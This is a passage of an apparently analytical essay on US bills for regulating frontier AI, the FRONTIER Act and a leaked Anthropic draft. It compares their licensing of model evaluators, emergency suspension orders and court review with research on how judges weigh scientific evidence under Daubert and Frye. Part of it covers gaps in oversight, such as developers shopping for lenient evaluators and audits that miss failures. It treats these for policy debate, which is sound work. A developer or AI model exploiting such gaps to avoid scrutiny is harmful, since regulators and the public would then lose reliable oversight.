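Obernolte introduced a revised version on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists five original cosponsors. The new bill has no expiry date, and its preemption covers three subjects related to catastrophic risk: disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. It puts oversight under a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary of Commerce would appoint.

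The FRONTIER Act is not law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Any bill that the present Congress hasn't passed when it ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

### One model under the FRONTIER Act

Suppose a company plans to release a model and relies on the forty-task hacking test from earlier sections. Over the past three years it has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion developing AI. It is therefore a "very large frontier developer" under the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and all of the bill's duties apply to it.

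The company writes and publishes a framework that must incorporate "widely-accepted" national, international and industry practices for reducing risk. This is an acceptance clause like California's, but the Under Secretary must also issue minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year. If those requirements covered elicitation, testing with one attempt per task would no longer satisfy the law just because the company's competitors did the same.

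Under the bill, the company must publish its test results no later than the day it releases the model, but it doesn't need anyone's approval to release it. Whoever judges the hacking test may well do so when the public is already using the model.

Each year, an outside auditor checks whether the company has "substantially complied" with its own framework, following "generally accepted" auditing methods. The auditor doesn't need a licence. The company may pay the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other.

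The company must also hire an IVO to assess whether its safeguards are good enough. An applicant for an IVO licence sends the Under Secretary a plan setting out its benchmarks, metrics and methods, its staff's qualifications, and how it will keep up with new models. Before granting the licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that "every element of the applicant's plan is adequate to ensure" acceptable safety in the models it assesses.

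Of all the measures, this is the closest to Daubert, because an official checks the method against stated requirements, regardless of who accepts it. But the wording is stricter than Daubert's flexible list. No set of tests can *ensure* that a model is safe, so an Under Secretary who took the sentence literally could not license anyone. In practice she would have to read "ensure" as a weaker standard, and the bill contains no guidance on which one.

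Her regulations must also provide for panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks, who would advise her on granting and revoking licences. The bill leaves open who sits on the panels, whether they vote in public and whether she has to explain why she rejects their advice. Those details decide whether a panel can embarrass an official who ignores it, as the Aduhelm committee did. The panels would advise only on licences, so the bill does not provide for sending them a particular model's results.

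Once it has a licence, the IVO gets access to the company's unredacted records, staff and systems, and reports at least every six months. It sends each report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company can't negotiate over a draft the government hasn't seen, though it can still argue with the IVO before there is a report. The company has fourteen days to describe how it will fix any problems, and the IVO has another seven to say whether the plan is enough. Within thirty days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. If the Under Secretary doubts a finding, she can order another assessment to try to reproduce it.

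This divides the work roughly as Faigman did for courts. The Under Secretary decides the general question of whether a method can show what the IVO says it shows, and her answer applies to every company the IVO assesses. The IVO decides the particular question of whether a specific test at one company was adequate.

The IVO also has to answer a non-technical question, whether a model achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. If a model brings benefits worth $5 billion a year and has a one in a thousand chance each year of contributing to a disaster that costs $1 trillion, the expected loss is $1 billion and the model passes. If the chance is one in a hundred, the expected loss is $10 billion and it fails. The IVO cannot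 distinguish those two probabilities using forty hacking tasks, so its verdict would depend heavily on its own guess. Cheng would let citizens decide how much danger the public should accept for the sake of a useful product, but under the bill a licensed private firm chosen by the developer makes the first judgment.

A company doesn't break the law just by failing the benchmark. The penalties, up to $1 million per violation per day, are for refusing access, failing to respond to the IVO, misleading the government and similar misconduct. The Under Secretary could close this gap, since she may set rules for when a company must take corrective action. The bill itself relies mainly on publicity until the danger becomes imminent.

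**Revocation.** The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence on certain findings, for example that new technology has made its methods obsolete, or that models it verified have failed to reach acceptable levels. This makes track record, which Goldman uses to judge experts, a legal test. The test is limited because failures are hard to see. Catastrophes are rare, so a careless IVO could go years without one, and someone would have to test the models again to find the failure. An IVO can also keep its licence by showing that it reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't carry out. That is fair, but it encourages IVOs to protect themselves by writing long lists of recommendations.

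An IVO risks little beyond losing its licence. Victims of a catastrophe could sue it only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and they would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

If the IVO decides that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce. The threshold is a present or impending risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The Secretary can issue a provisional order suspending the model without waiting for an IVO, after only a preliminary determination. She normally has to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this if the danger is too close.

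A provisional order lasts 45 days at most. The company can ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. A final order needs a written finding with its factual basis. It lasts 90 days and can be renewed only on a new finding. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, she must apply them and attach the result. She must consult the Under Secretary but can overrule her, and she doesn't have to consult any panel.

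A company can challenge a final order in the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., and then appeal to the D.C. Circuit. The order stays in force during review, and the judges may set it aside only if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. This resembles the deference Joiner gave trial judges. The court would decide whether the Secretary reasoned sensibly from the evidence, which is much easier than deciding whether the model is dangerous. No court can review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, unless the company argues that the law itself is unconstitutional, so the company could lose its main product for up to 45 days before any judge looked at the reasons.

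| Step | Who decides | On what basis | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | The developer | Acceptance, plus the Under Secretary's minimum requirements | The Under Secretary, by changing the requirements |
| Yearly audit | An outside auditor | The developer's own framework, by accepted auditing methods | The bill names nobody |
| IVO licence | The Under Secretary | Listed findings, with expert advice | Federal courts, under general administrative law |
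| Assessment | The IVO | Benefits against risk, by the methods in its plan | The Under Secretary can order another assessment |
| Emergency order | The Secretary of Commerce | A written finding, using published methods if there are any | The federal courts in Washington, D.C. |

State governments would lose most of their say under the bill. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as targets of the preemption clause. State attorneys general could still receive reports and sue developers over violations of the federal duties. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online critique of the bill, points out that the preemption does not depend on the new duties, so if a court struck down the disclosure rules, for example, the states could still be barred from replacing them.

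### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been sending to congressional offices. Evaluators would again check developers' models, but on easier terms. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, that developers could pay them as long as payment didn't depend on the result, and that they would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. They would need no licence. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), a critical article in the newsletter Transformer, says that evaluators could certify themselves and that Commerce could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model.

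To stop a model, Commerce would have to make its own case in federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk. The casualty and damage thresholds would be the same as in the FRONTIER Act. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. Stanciuc adds that no other agency or official could suspend a model.

This draft would give a generalist judge more power than Daubert did. She would decide whether the model is dangerous, not just whether a jury may hear an expert say so. She would do so afresh, on evidence that government specialists had already weighed. Judges' skill with technical evidence therefore matters far more under this draft than under the FRONTIER Act, where a judge only reviews someone else's reasoning.

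The two bills also differ in who bears the risk of delay. Both require the government to show that a model is dangerous, rather than requiring the developer to show that it is safe. But under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary acts first and a court reviews the order weeks later, whereas under Anthropic's draft the model stays on sale until the government persuades a judge.

### The critics

Bullock criticised the lack of licensing. Hashim quotes him as predicting that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Arthur Andersen's record with Enron gives him good reason to worry. Licensing wouldn't end the competition, since developers would pick their own IVOs under the FRONTIER Act too, but it would set a minimum standard, and auditors could lose their licences.

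Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed rating evaluators and assigning them to developers to prevent "evaluator shopping", according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. That idea seems hard to reconcile with a bill that lets evaluators certify themselves and forbids Commerce to set standards for them. In the framework, Anthropic also said that Congress should not override state law without passing a federal law at least as strong as the company's own proposal. Its October draft would have overridden state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. According to Hashim, it would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk.

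Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". One of his objections is that it requires the judge to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model on sale. A judge would be very unlikely to ignore that harm after hearing Commerce argue that the model might kill fifty people, but a developer's lawyers will use the omission to their advantage. Calvin also thinks the draft would probably make it harder than it is today to get a court order blocking a frontier model.

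Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, notes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that an evaluator chosen by the company would probably be the government's only source of information from inside it. Commerce would have to win in court against the company with evidence that the company's own unlicensed contractor had chosen to collect.

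The critics also objected that the draft would be hard to change. If neither Commerce nor the states can write standards, only Congress can strengthen the requirements, and it moves slowly. Nat Purser, of the AI auditing group AVERI, told Hashim that a law which overrides many state safety laws should at least create federal rules "that can evolve in time". A fixed list of requirements would become outdated, as the British lifeboat rules did. Hashim does credit the draft with some improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including its provisions on company security and on AI systems that automate AI research.

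### The case for going to court first

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's dealings with the federal government, defended the court requirement by comparing it with existing laws on workplace safety and dangerous chemicals, which let the government ask a court to act quickly in an emergency. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs a guard against abuse, but agreed that the standard for using it shouldn't be so high that nobody ever does.

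Mowshowitz replied that ordinary workplace hazards don't threaten irreversible loss of control, and that even for those hazards a court can issue a temporary order before the employer is notified. Cimino's comparison is correct about who has to ask whom. Whether the same arrangement would work for AI depends on how soon a judge could act and how little evidence she would need. A judge who must decide every question afresh and weigh the harm to the developer will probably act slowly.

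The government's recent actions against Anthropic strengthen the argument for the court. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had blacklisted the company as a supply chain risk, and The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the company was fighting this in court in June. The same month the federal government placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models. President Trump had also just signed an executive order on the most powerful models, but Quartz (2026) describes its approach as voluntary, so it gave companies no set procedure for disputing a finding of danger. Even Hashim says that a "capricious executive branch" had targeted Anthropic. A Secretary of Commerce who answers to the president might use an emergency order against a company the president dislikes and hide that motive behind technical findings, which few outsiders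 can check.

The FRONTIER Act contains safeguards against this. Orders must give reasons, and they expire. The Secretary can't issue a second provisional order over the same conduct unless the facts are materially different. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk by any other route, and a company could sue if one tried. The weak point is that no judge is involved for 45 days.

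The draft also would not clearly have protected Anthropic from the government's action in June. Cimino said that the court procedure wouldn't replace the government's national security powers or export controls, which officials had used then. The FRONTIER Act might offer slightly more protection, since its ban on other routes would cover an export control that rested substantially on imminent catastrophic risk. But an official could give a different reason for the control, such as keeping a technology away from a rival country.

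Mowshowitz takes the danger of abuse seriously but would still have the government act first, through a formal procedure that the company could quickly challenge in court. Neither bill provides this, since the FRONTIER Act lets the government act at once but keeps the courts out for weeks, and Anthropic's draft involves a court before the government can act. Letting a judge hear a challenge to a provisional order within a few days would address most of the concern about arbitrary power without leaving a dangerous model on sale in the meantime.

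### What Anthropic promised to change

Cimino responded within days of the leak. He called the preemption wording "not precise enough" and said Anthropic would revise it to make clear that states keep an important role, including in setting standards for independent evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut a model down. This concession is significant because, if California or New York could set standards for evaluators, a state might supply the licensing that the federal draft left out, and a federal judge could then hear from evaluators whom a public authority had vetted.

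He was vaguer about the rest. He said that the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion came from California law and that it was probably time to look at them again. He promised only to continue the discussion on the court procedure. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay that sets out new principles for AI legislation. Amodei writes that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers will withhold a suspect model, either by choice or because the law makes them.

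## Can judges apply scientific criteria? The studies

Under Anthropic's draft bill, a federal judge would decide for herself, on technical evidence, whether an AI model is dangerous. In 1993, Chief Justice Rehnquist doubted that judges could do much of this kind of work. Since then, researchers have asked judges to explain the Daubert factors, given them flawed research to assess, and counted what they do in real cases.

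### Explaining the factors

The best-known study, *Asking the gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001), surveyed 400 state judges, a sample meant to be nationally representative. The judges gave telephone interviews, then answered a second set of questions by telephone or post. Response rates were 71% and 81%, which is high for people this busy.

The judges overwhelmingly supported the gatekeeping role, whichever test their own state used, but far fewer could say what the factors meant. Only 5% (about 20 judges) showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, and only 4% (about 16) of error rate. Sampling error is too small to explain these low figures, since with a sample of 400 the true share for falsifiability is between about 3% and 8%.

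A claim is falsifiable if some observation could show it is wrong. The Daubert opinion used this idea to explain testability. "This model cannot break into the forty practice computers" is falsifiable, because the model might break into one. "This model is safe when people use it responsibly" may not be falsifiable, if its developer can call every harmful use irresponsible.

Error rates are harder to interpret than they look because a test can have a low overall error rate and still make the mistake that matters. Suppose that 95 of every 100 models are harmless and five are dangerous. A test that passed every model would be right 95% of the time but miss all five dangerous ones. Someone who knows only that an error rate should be low would accept that test.

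Judges had less trouble with peer review and general acceptance. They disagreed about how much each factor mattered, though they gave general acceptance the most weight. Most thought they could separate "scientific" from merely technical knowledge, but how well they could apply the Daubert factors had little bearing on what they called science. Gatowski and colleagues concluded that the judges had absorbed Daubert's rhetoric but not its substance.

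The 4% and 5% figures need some care. The judges answered questions by telephone, with no briefs, no expert to question and no lawyer to point out weak spots. Explaining a concept unprompted is harder than using it when someone else raises it. Many people who would struggle to define a confound can see what is wrong with a drug trial that gave the drug only to the healthier patients. Nobody put the same questions to working scientists, so it's hard to know how far below them the judges fell. The respondents were also state judges, answering only a few years after Daubert, and some of their courts had never adopted it.

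Still, a judge who needs a lawyer to explain error rates depends on having a good one, and a certifier who hears only from the developer has no such lawyer.

### Leaning on general acceptance

A later survey, Jurs's *The Gatekeeper's Toolbox* (2015), asked judges which factors helped them but did not test whether the judges understood those factors. Jurs wrote to 996 judges on the main trial courts of six states, with one state that used Frye and one that used Daubert in each of three regions. Only 158 judges, about 16%, answered every question, and they were probably the ones most interested in expert evidence.

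| Factor | Share of judges who called it helpful |
|---|---|
| General acceptance | 96% |
| The technique can be and has been tested | 91% |
| Peer review or publication | 88% |
| Standards controlling the technique | 81% |
| Error rate | 70% |

Jurs also reports that 93% of the judges in the 2001 survey called general acceptance useful and 92% called peer review useful. These figures aren't comparable to the 4% and 5%, because judges can find a factor useful without being able to explain it. If the older results are roughly right, many judges find error rate useful but can't explain it.

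Written opinions follow the same pattern. Jurs reports that Dixon and Gill studied reported civil cases from the 1990s and that Groscup and colleagues studied criminal ones. Both teams found that judges discussed general acceptance and peer review more often than the other Daubert factors. *The Hidden Daubert Factor (2014)* notes that judges have difficulty with error rate and use it less than the other factors. Dahir and colleagues (2005) asked state judges about psychological evidence such as syndromes and offender profiles, and found that they relied on general acceptance and the expert's qualifications.

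Interviews help to explain how this happens. For *What Do the Gatekeepers See?*, Nir and Liu (2021) spoke to 41 judges in a state that still uses Frye and found that the general reputation of a type of forensic evidence strongly influenced them. Judges applying Frye are supposed to consult the field. But a technique's reputation among judges and lawyers isn't the same as its standing among scientists, and can come simply from decades of use in court.

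So a judge given five factors may in practice use only two, both of which depend on what other people think of the method. Cheng could fairly argue from this that if judges end up deferring anyway, they should do it openly and find out properly what the experts believe. Faigman would answer that the judges aren't doing the job Daubert gave them and should be made to do it. The surveys can't settle this, because they don't show whether the judges who relied on acceptance made worse decisions than the few who worked through error rates.

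(Judges may also attend to error without using the term. A judge who asks whether the examiner already knew which answer the police wanted is asking about a source of mistakes, even if the words "error rate" never appear in her ruling.)

### Giving judges a flawed study

Experiments get closer to what judges do, because the researcher knows which evidence is bad. Kovera and McAuliff (2000), in *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations*, had judges read a description of an expert's psychological research, and changed the details between versions. In some, the work had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Some versions were sound, while others had a flaw of a kind that turns up in every field. Each flaw could easily occur in a test of whether an AI model helps novices with dangerous laboratory work:

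- **A missing control group.** Ten of fifty novices finish the task with the model's help. Nobody has tried the task on novices without the model, so nobody can tell whether it helped.
- **A confound.** There is a second group without the model, but its members also had twice as long.
- **Experimenter bias.** The person marking the work knows who used the model, and hopes to find that it made no difference.

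Seventeen percent of the judges said they would admit the evidence. The judges were not gullible, since most refused it, but they refused a sound study about as readily as a flawed one.

For a certifier this is an awkward kind of strictness. What an approval is worth depends on the ratio between two chances:

P(approve | the test is sound) / P(approve | the test is flawed)

A gatekeeper who approves 60% of sound tests and 20% of flawed ones has a ratio of 3, so her approval triples the odds that a test is sound. If she approves 17% of each, the ratio is 1, and her approval gives the public no evidence that a test is sound, even though she rarely grants it. Counting refusals therefore can't show whether a regulator judges tests well.

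The judges' decisions tracked how valid they believed the study was, how well they expected jurors to cope with it, and how much they trusted cross-examination to expose its flaws. But their beliefs about validity were often mistaken.

Publication in a peer-reviewed journal had no effect on their decisions either, although around nine in ten judges in the surveys call peer review helpful. Judges may say they use a criterion because they know they are supposed to. Or judges who could read a description of the study may have seen no need for an editor's opinion, which would be reasonable. In either case, a survey of what officials say they look for is poor evidence of what they will act on.

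Judges with scientific training rated the valid study higher and the confounded study lower than untrained judges did. Training made no difference to how judges rated the study with no control group or the one with possible experimenter bias. The researchers didn't assign the training, so part of its apparent benefit may come from other differences between judges who had it and those who didn't.

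### Judges compared with jurors

Daubert made the judge a gatekeeper partly to protect jurors from bad science, but that reason is weaker if jurors assess science as well as judges do. McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez later ran a similar experiment in which people eligible for jury service assessed studies with the same three flaws. The participants marked down the study with no control group, but not the one with a confound or the one with a biased experimenter. They did poorly, but not clearly worse than the judges.

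Steiner-Dillon (2019), in *Epistemic Exceptionalism*, reviewed the wider research on how judges think and found that they are less prone than laypeople to some kinds of error, but that the differences are generally small. He argues that generalist judges have little advantage over jurors in interpreting complex evidence on non-legal questions.

His main complaint is that courts assume otherwise. They often apply the rules on expert evidence more loosely when a judge tries a case without a jury, because they think a judge won't be misled. A judge ruling under Anthropic's draft might likewise admit testimony that she would have kept from a jury, and then have to rely on her own ability to recognize its flaws.

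Faigman prefers judges to jurors because a higher court can review judges' rulings, not because judges are cleverer. But having to give a reviewable ruling doesn't enable a judge to notice a missing control group.

### 575 real rulings

A hypothetical case costs a judge nothing, so it is worth knowing what judges do when a real lawsuit depends on the answer. Daubert Tracker, a commercial database, collects rulings on challenged experts, including many that the main legal databases leave out. Five researchers coded a random 575 of the 11,095 rulings it held from federal trial courts between 2015 and 2018. The judges admitted the evidence in full in 55% of them, limited it in 22% and excluded it in 23%. The results varied with the expert's discipline:

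| Expert's field | Admitted | Limited | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 67% | 9% | 24% |
| Medicine and health | 62% | 20% | 18% |
| Economics | 60% | 22% | 18% |
| Engineering | 46% | 30% | 24% |
| Other social science | 46% | 23% | 31% |

Natural scientists were 19 percentage points more likely than social scientists to be fully admitted, even after controlling for the expert's credentials, which side hired the expert and several other factors. Doctors and other health experts had a 15-point advantage.

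Judges limited or excluded engineers' evidence more than half the time, even though the public regards engineering as quite scientific. This counts against the theory that judges who can't assess a method go by how scientific the field sounds. Nobody checked whether the experts' methods were sound. The social scientists in these cases may have offered weaker evidence, in which case the judges were doing their job.

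Allowing for the other factors, the largest gap was between prosecutors' experts, who had about a 69% chance of full admission, and criminal defendants' experts, who had about 34%. Criminal cases made up only 5% of the sample, roughly thirty rulings, so the size of that gap is very uncertain.

If a field's prestige does affect how judges rate a study, AI evaluations are very vulnerable to that bias because they borrow from so many fields. A study of whether a model gives people false beliefs looks like psychology, so it would have to be better done than a hacking test, which looks like engineering, to be taken as seriously.

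### Judges and forensic science

Criminal judges deal with forensic science more often than any other kind of science. *Judges and Forensic Science Education* (Garrett, Gardner and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 164 judges from 39 states who had attended training at the National Judicial College. On average, the judges estimated that 37.4% of their past cases had involved forensic evidence, that 14.7% of cases had included a hearing on admissibility, and that they had ruled forensic evidence inadmissible in 13.5% of cases. These figures rely on the judges' memories, and judges who sign up for courses may scrutinise evidence more closely than their colleagues do.

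The judges rated DNA the most reliable kind of forensic evidence and bite marks and shoe prints the least reliable. They seemed to underestimate the error rates of most methods, but much less than laypeople, lawyers and even some forensic practitioners did.

That comparison is the best evidence for Faigman's side in any of these studies. Generalists estimated how often a technique goes wrong more accurately than some of the people who practise it. They didn't need laboratory skill, because it was enough to be outside the field and have no career invested in it.

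Judges with more training in forensic evidence were more likely to see themselves as gatekeepers and reported excluding more evidence. Yet Garrett and colleagues found no association between training and how reliable the judges thought the various methods were. Cheng warns that a little training in statistics may stop a judge from deferring to experts without enabling her to decide well, and these results roughly fit that warning. They don't prove it, because a survey taken at one time can't separate the effects of training from differences in who chose to take it. Only 29.6% of the judges reported more than a week of such training.

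### Tutorials, advisers and clerks

Judges who handle scientific cases well seem to do it by arranging for help. In *The State of Science in the Courtroom* (2025), Petroff, a scientist who spent a year at the Federal Judicial Center, describes conversations with seven current and retired federal judges. The judges had served an average of 24 years, and many were advising on a new edition of the courts' science manual, so they are closer to the best case than the typical one.

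Three of the judges hold tutorials, in which both sides spend about half a day teaching the judge the basic science without discussing the dispute itself. One judge asks each side's lead expert to spend a morning telling him what they agree on, and to name an article or two. This combines the two approaches, because the judge learns what the experts accept and then uses it to judge what they dispute. An AI certifier could do the same with a developer's testers and an outside team. If they agreed that ten attempts per task were too few, she would not need to settle the rest of their argument.

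Other judges preferred technical advisers, hearings or reading, and one suggested using law clerks, the young lawyers who assist a judge. One judge said that working hard at the science had helped, "even though I realized I was the dumbest person in the room". Judges commonly complained about time, since they have to decide fairly quickly what a jury will hear, with hundreds of other cases waiting.

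Judges rarely use outside help. Of the 118 judges in Jurs's survey who had ruled on a challenge to an expert's reliability, 86% had held a hearing with testimony and 54% had questioned a witness themselves. Only nine had ever used an independent expert, and four a special master, who is an outsider appointed to handle part of a case. Steiner-Dillon thinks independent experts are scarce partly because judges don't notice that they need them, and would change the rules to make appointing one the norm. In *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence*, Hans and Saks discuss options that go further, including replacing generalist judges with expert ones.

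### The dispute over the judges' manual

The courts' main written aid is the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a set of guides by scientists and lawyers that the Federal Judicial Center produces with the National Academies. Four of the seven judges in Petroff's study relied on it. Two suspected that many other judges, and most clerks, had never heard of it.

The fourth edition came out in December 2025, the first update in about fifteen years, with new chapters on computer science, artificial intelligence and climate science. In late January, 27 Republican state attorneys general wrote to the Center to object to the climate chapter, according to Eos' *Climate Science Has No Place in Scientific Reference Manual for Judges* (2026). They called it "advocacy-based" and said its authors had apparently consulted nobody who disagreed with their idea of the consensus. Columbia Law School's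 *Defending the Climate Science Reference Guide* (2026) reports that 22 of them also asked Congress to investigate the Center and perhaps cut off its funding.

On 6 February the Center's director replied in one sentence that the Center had omitted the chapter (Bloomberg Government, *Judiciary Cuts Climate Part of Science Manual After Backlash*, 2026). Twenty-eight other contributors to the manual protested in an open letter, quoted in *‘Political Attack’*. They argued that judges would now have to rely on paid witnesses and the parties' framing of the science, which could hurt both sides in climate lawsuits.

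The National Academies kept the chapter on their own website for six months. In that time Republican officials asked the Trump administration to withdraw the Academies' federal grants, and in July the president ordered officials to look at the Academies' funding. *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process* (Clark, 2026) reports that the Academies took the chapter down on 7 August and announced a review, which a spokesperson expected to finish by the fall. The review covers how the Academies produced the chapter, and they stressed that it does not concern the validity of climate science.

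The chapter's critics make two separate complaints, and the much stronger one is about conflicts of interest. Jessica Wentz and Radley Horton, who wrote the chapter, are both affiliated with a climate law centre at Columbia University. Pielke (2026), in *"Behind the Scenes" at the National Academies*, says that the chapter took more than 40% of its text on linking extreme weather to climate change, word for word or lightly altered, from an article whose lead author also works with a law firm suing fossil fuel companies. If so, judges should have been told. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) thinks that the influence of advocates has tainted the whole of this year's manual, but one chapter is weak evidence for that.

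Mogensen (2026), *National Academy of Sciences pulls climate chapter from judges' manual*, quotes a statement in which Wentz and Horton reply that outside scientists and judges reviewed their work to the same standard as every other chapter. The two sides' points are compatible, since peer reviewers can approve a passage without knowing who first wrote it, and a passage by a lawyer with a stake in the issue can still be accurate.

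The weaker complaint is that the chapter should have given space to dissenters. Faigman told Eos that a guide to the measles vaccine would have no duty to include people who oppose vaccination. That seems right for a manual meant to tell judges where a field stands. Tryon (2026), in the opinion piece *Courts need to remove climate-activist thumb from the scales of justice*, makes the more basic objection that the manual treats broad consensus as the highest certainty science can offer. Supporters of Daubert have made a more careful version of that argument for years.

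The episode weakens the hope that a good manual will free generalists from deferring to experts. A judge who learns climate science from the manual is deferring to whoever wrote the chapter, and has little way to check whom they relied on. She also depends on whoever can get the chapter removed. The Center gave no reasons in its letter, so a judge couldn't tell whether it had found an error or given in to a threat.

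Written guidance on AI evaluations would run into the same difficulty sooner, because most people who know the subject well work for an AI company, have worked for one, or want contracts from one. Judge Pointer avoided such conflicts of interest by picking scientists who had never studied breast implants, but guidance should be written by people who have studied its subject. An agency could instead publish the authors' employers, the sources of any borrowed text and the reviewers' comments, and explain why whenever it withdrew a page.

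### An agency's advantages, and a court's

Two-thirds of the judges in Jurs's survey reported seeing a challenge to an expert's reliability in no more than 5% of cases with experts, so they have little chance to practise assessing it. The office that would license auditors under the FRONTIER Act would review testing methods all year, and could hire a statistician to assess error rates and a penetration tester to assess the hacking tasks. The finding that 4% of judges understood error rates is therefore very weak evidence about how an agency would perform, provided the official who signs the licence listens to the people she has hired.

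People learn from repetition only if they find out when they were wrong, and a regulator who approves a bad test may never find out. Kovera and McAuliff's method offers a way around this. Someone could slip invented evaluation reports into the normal work of the regulator's office, some sound and some with a missing control group or a marker who knew the answers, and count how many of each kind the staff approved. This would measure the office's error rate. It would be cheap, and far more informative than asking the staff whether they found the criteria helpful.

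A reviewing court can't hire staff for one subject, and a judge might see one AI case in her career. Under the FRONTIER Act, the court would review only the Secretary of Commerce's reasoning, which is closer to what judges do every day. These studies tested whether judges can assess a method directly, as Anthropic's draft would require, but not whether they can review an official's reasoning. But the draft would also put the government and the developer on opposite sides in court, so one side could point out flaws such as a missing control group.

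Even under the FRONTIER Act, judges couldn't leave everything to the agency. In Loper Bright v. Raimondo (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies about what an unclear law means. AGU's *Ignoring Science Weakens Court Decisions* gives this change as a reason why judges need scientific guidance more than before. If an auditor sued after being refused a licence, a judge would have to decide what the bill means by "ensure", and she would need to understand what an error rate is to do that sensibly.

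## Did changing the legal test change what courts admitted?

Surveys and experiments test individual judges, but other researchers have looked at whole court systems to see whether moving from Frye to Daubert changed which experts could testify. If judges admit much the same evidence under either test, then in rules for AI evaluations, the choice between "generally accepted" and a list of factors matters less than who applies the test and what help they get.

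Researchers can study this question because American courts didn't all change tests at the same time. Every federal court switched to Daubert in June 1993, while the states switched one at a time or kept Frye.

### Federal civil cases

RAND's *Changes in the Standards for Admitting Expert Evidence in Federal Civil Cases* (2001), by Lloyd Dixon and Brian Gill, is based on 399 opinions that federal trial judges wrote between 1980 and 1999. According to Jurs and DeVito's *The Stricter Standard* (2013), Dixon and Gill found that judges examined reliability more closely after Daubert and that challenges to experts succeeded more often. Dixon and Gill couldn't tell whether these changes improved the outcomes of the affected cases.

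Krafka, Dunn and colleagues (2002), in *Judge and Attorney Experiences, Practices, and Concerns Regarding Expert Testimony*, surveyed judges instead of relying on written opinions. In 1991 and 1998 they asked every active federal trial judge about the judge's most recent civil trial with an expert witness, and got usable answers from 335 judges the first time and 303 the second. Judges had limited or excluded some expert testimony in 25% of those trials in the 1991 survey and 41% in the 1998 survey. The real increase was probably larger, because the surveys left out any case in which the judge had excluded every expert.

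The surveys had no comparison group, though, and Daubert wasn't the only legal change in 1993. A new procedural rule also required each side to hand over a written report from every expert it planned to call, with the expert's opinions, reasons and data. Of the judges who had used these reports, 58% said the reports helped them decide whether to admit an expert. Some of the extra exclusions may therefore have happened because judges saw the experts' reasoning before the trial. An AI law that made developers hand over their full test records might have a similar effect, whatever standard officials had to apply.

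### Criminal appeals

Groscup, Penrod and colleagues (2002), in *The Effects of Daubert on the Admissibility of Expert Testimony*, found much less change in criminal cases. They coded 693 appeals from 1988 to 1998, about half of them federal, by whether the court had adopted Daubert yet. Trial judges had admitted the disputed expert in 75% of cases before Daubert and 72% after. Appeals courts favoured admission in 68% of cases before and 72% after. Neither difference was statistically significant.

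These averages may hide a change for scientific experts, the group for whom Daubert should matter most. About a third of all the experts testified on police procedures, such as how drug dealers work. They were classed as "technical" experts, and judges admitted about 90% of that group in both periods. For scientific experts such as chemists and geneticists, the admission rate at trial fell from 66% to 50%. That fall was not statistically significant either, but with only 136 scientific experts in the sample, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

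### Watching where defendants take their cases

Edward Cheng, who later proposed the consensus rule, looked for a measure that didn't depend on written opinions or judges' memories. Cheng and Yoon (2005), in *Does Frye or Daubert Matter?*, used the choices of defence lawyers. Their method works like this:

1. Someone hurt by a faulty ladder sues the manufacturer in a Connecticut state court.
2. If the manufacturer is from another state and the claim is large enough, it has thirty days to move the case to the federal court in Connecticut. Lawyers call this removal.
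3. The federal court still applies Connecticut's law on faulty products, but it uses federal rules of evidence, including Daubert.
4. While the state courts use Frye, removal therefore replaces Frye with Daubert. Once the state courts adopt Daubert, removal no longer changes the test.
5. If defence lawyers think Daubert keeps out more of their opponents' experts, they should remove fewer cases after the state adopts it.

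The removal rate is the number of injury and similar lawsuits moved to federal court divided by the number filed in state court. It includes cases that later settle, as most do, and it reflects choices lawyers made when their clients' money was at stake.

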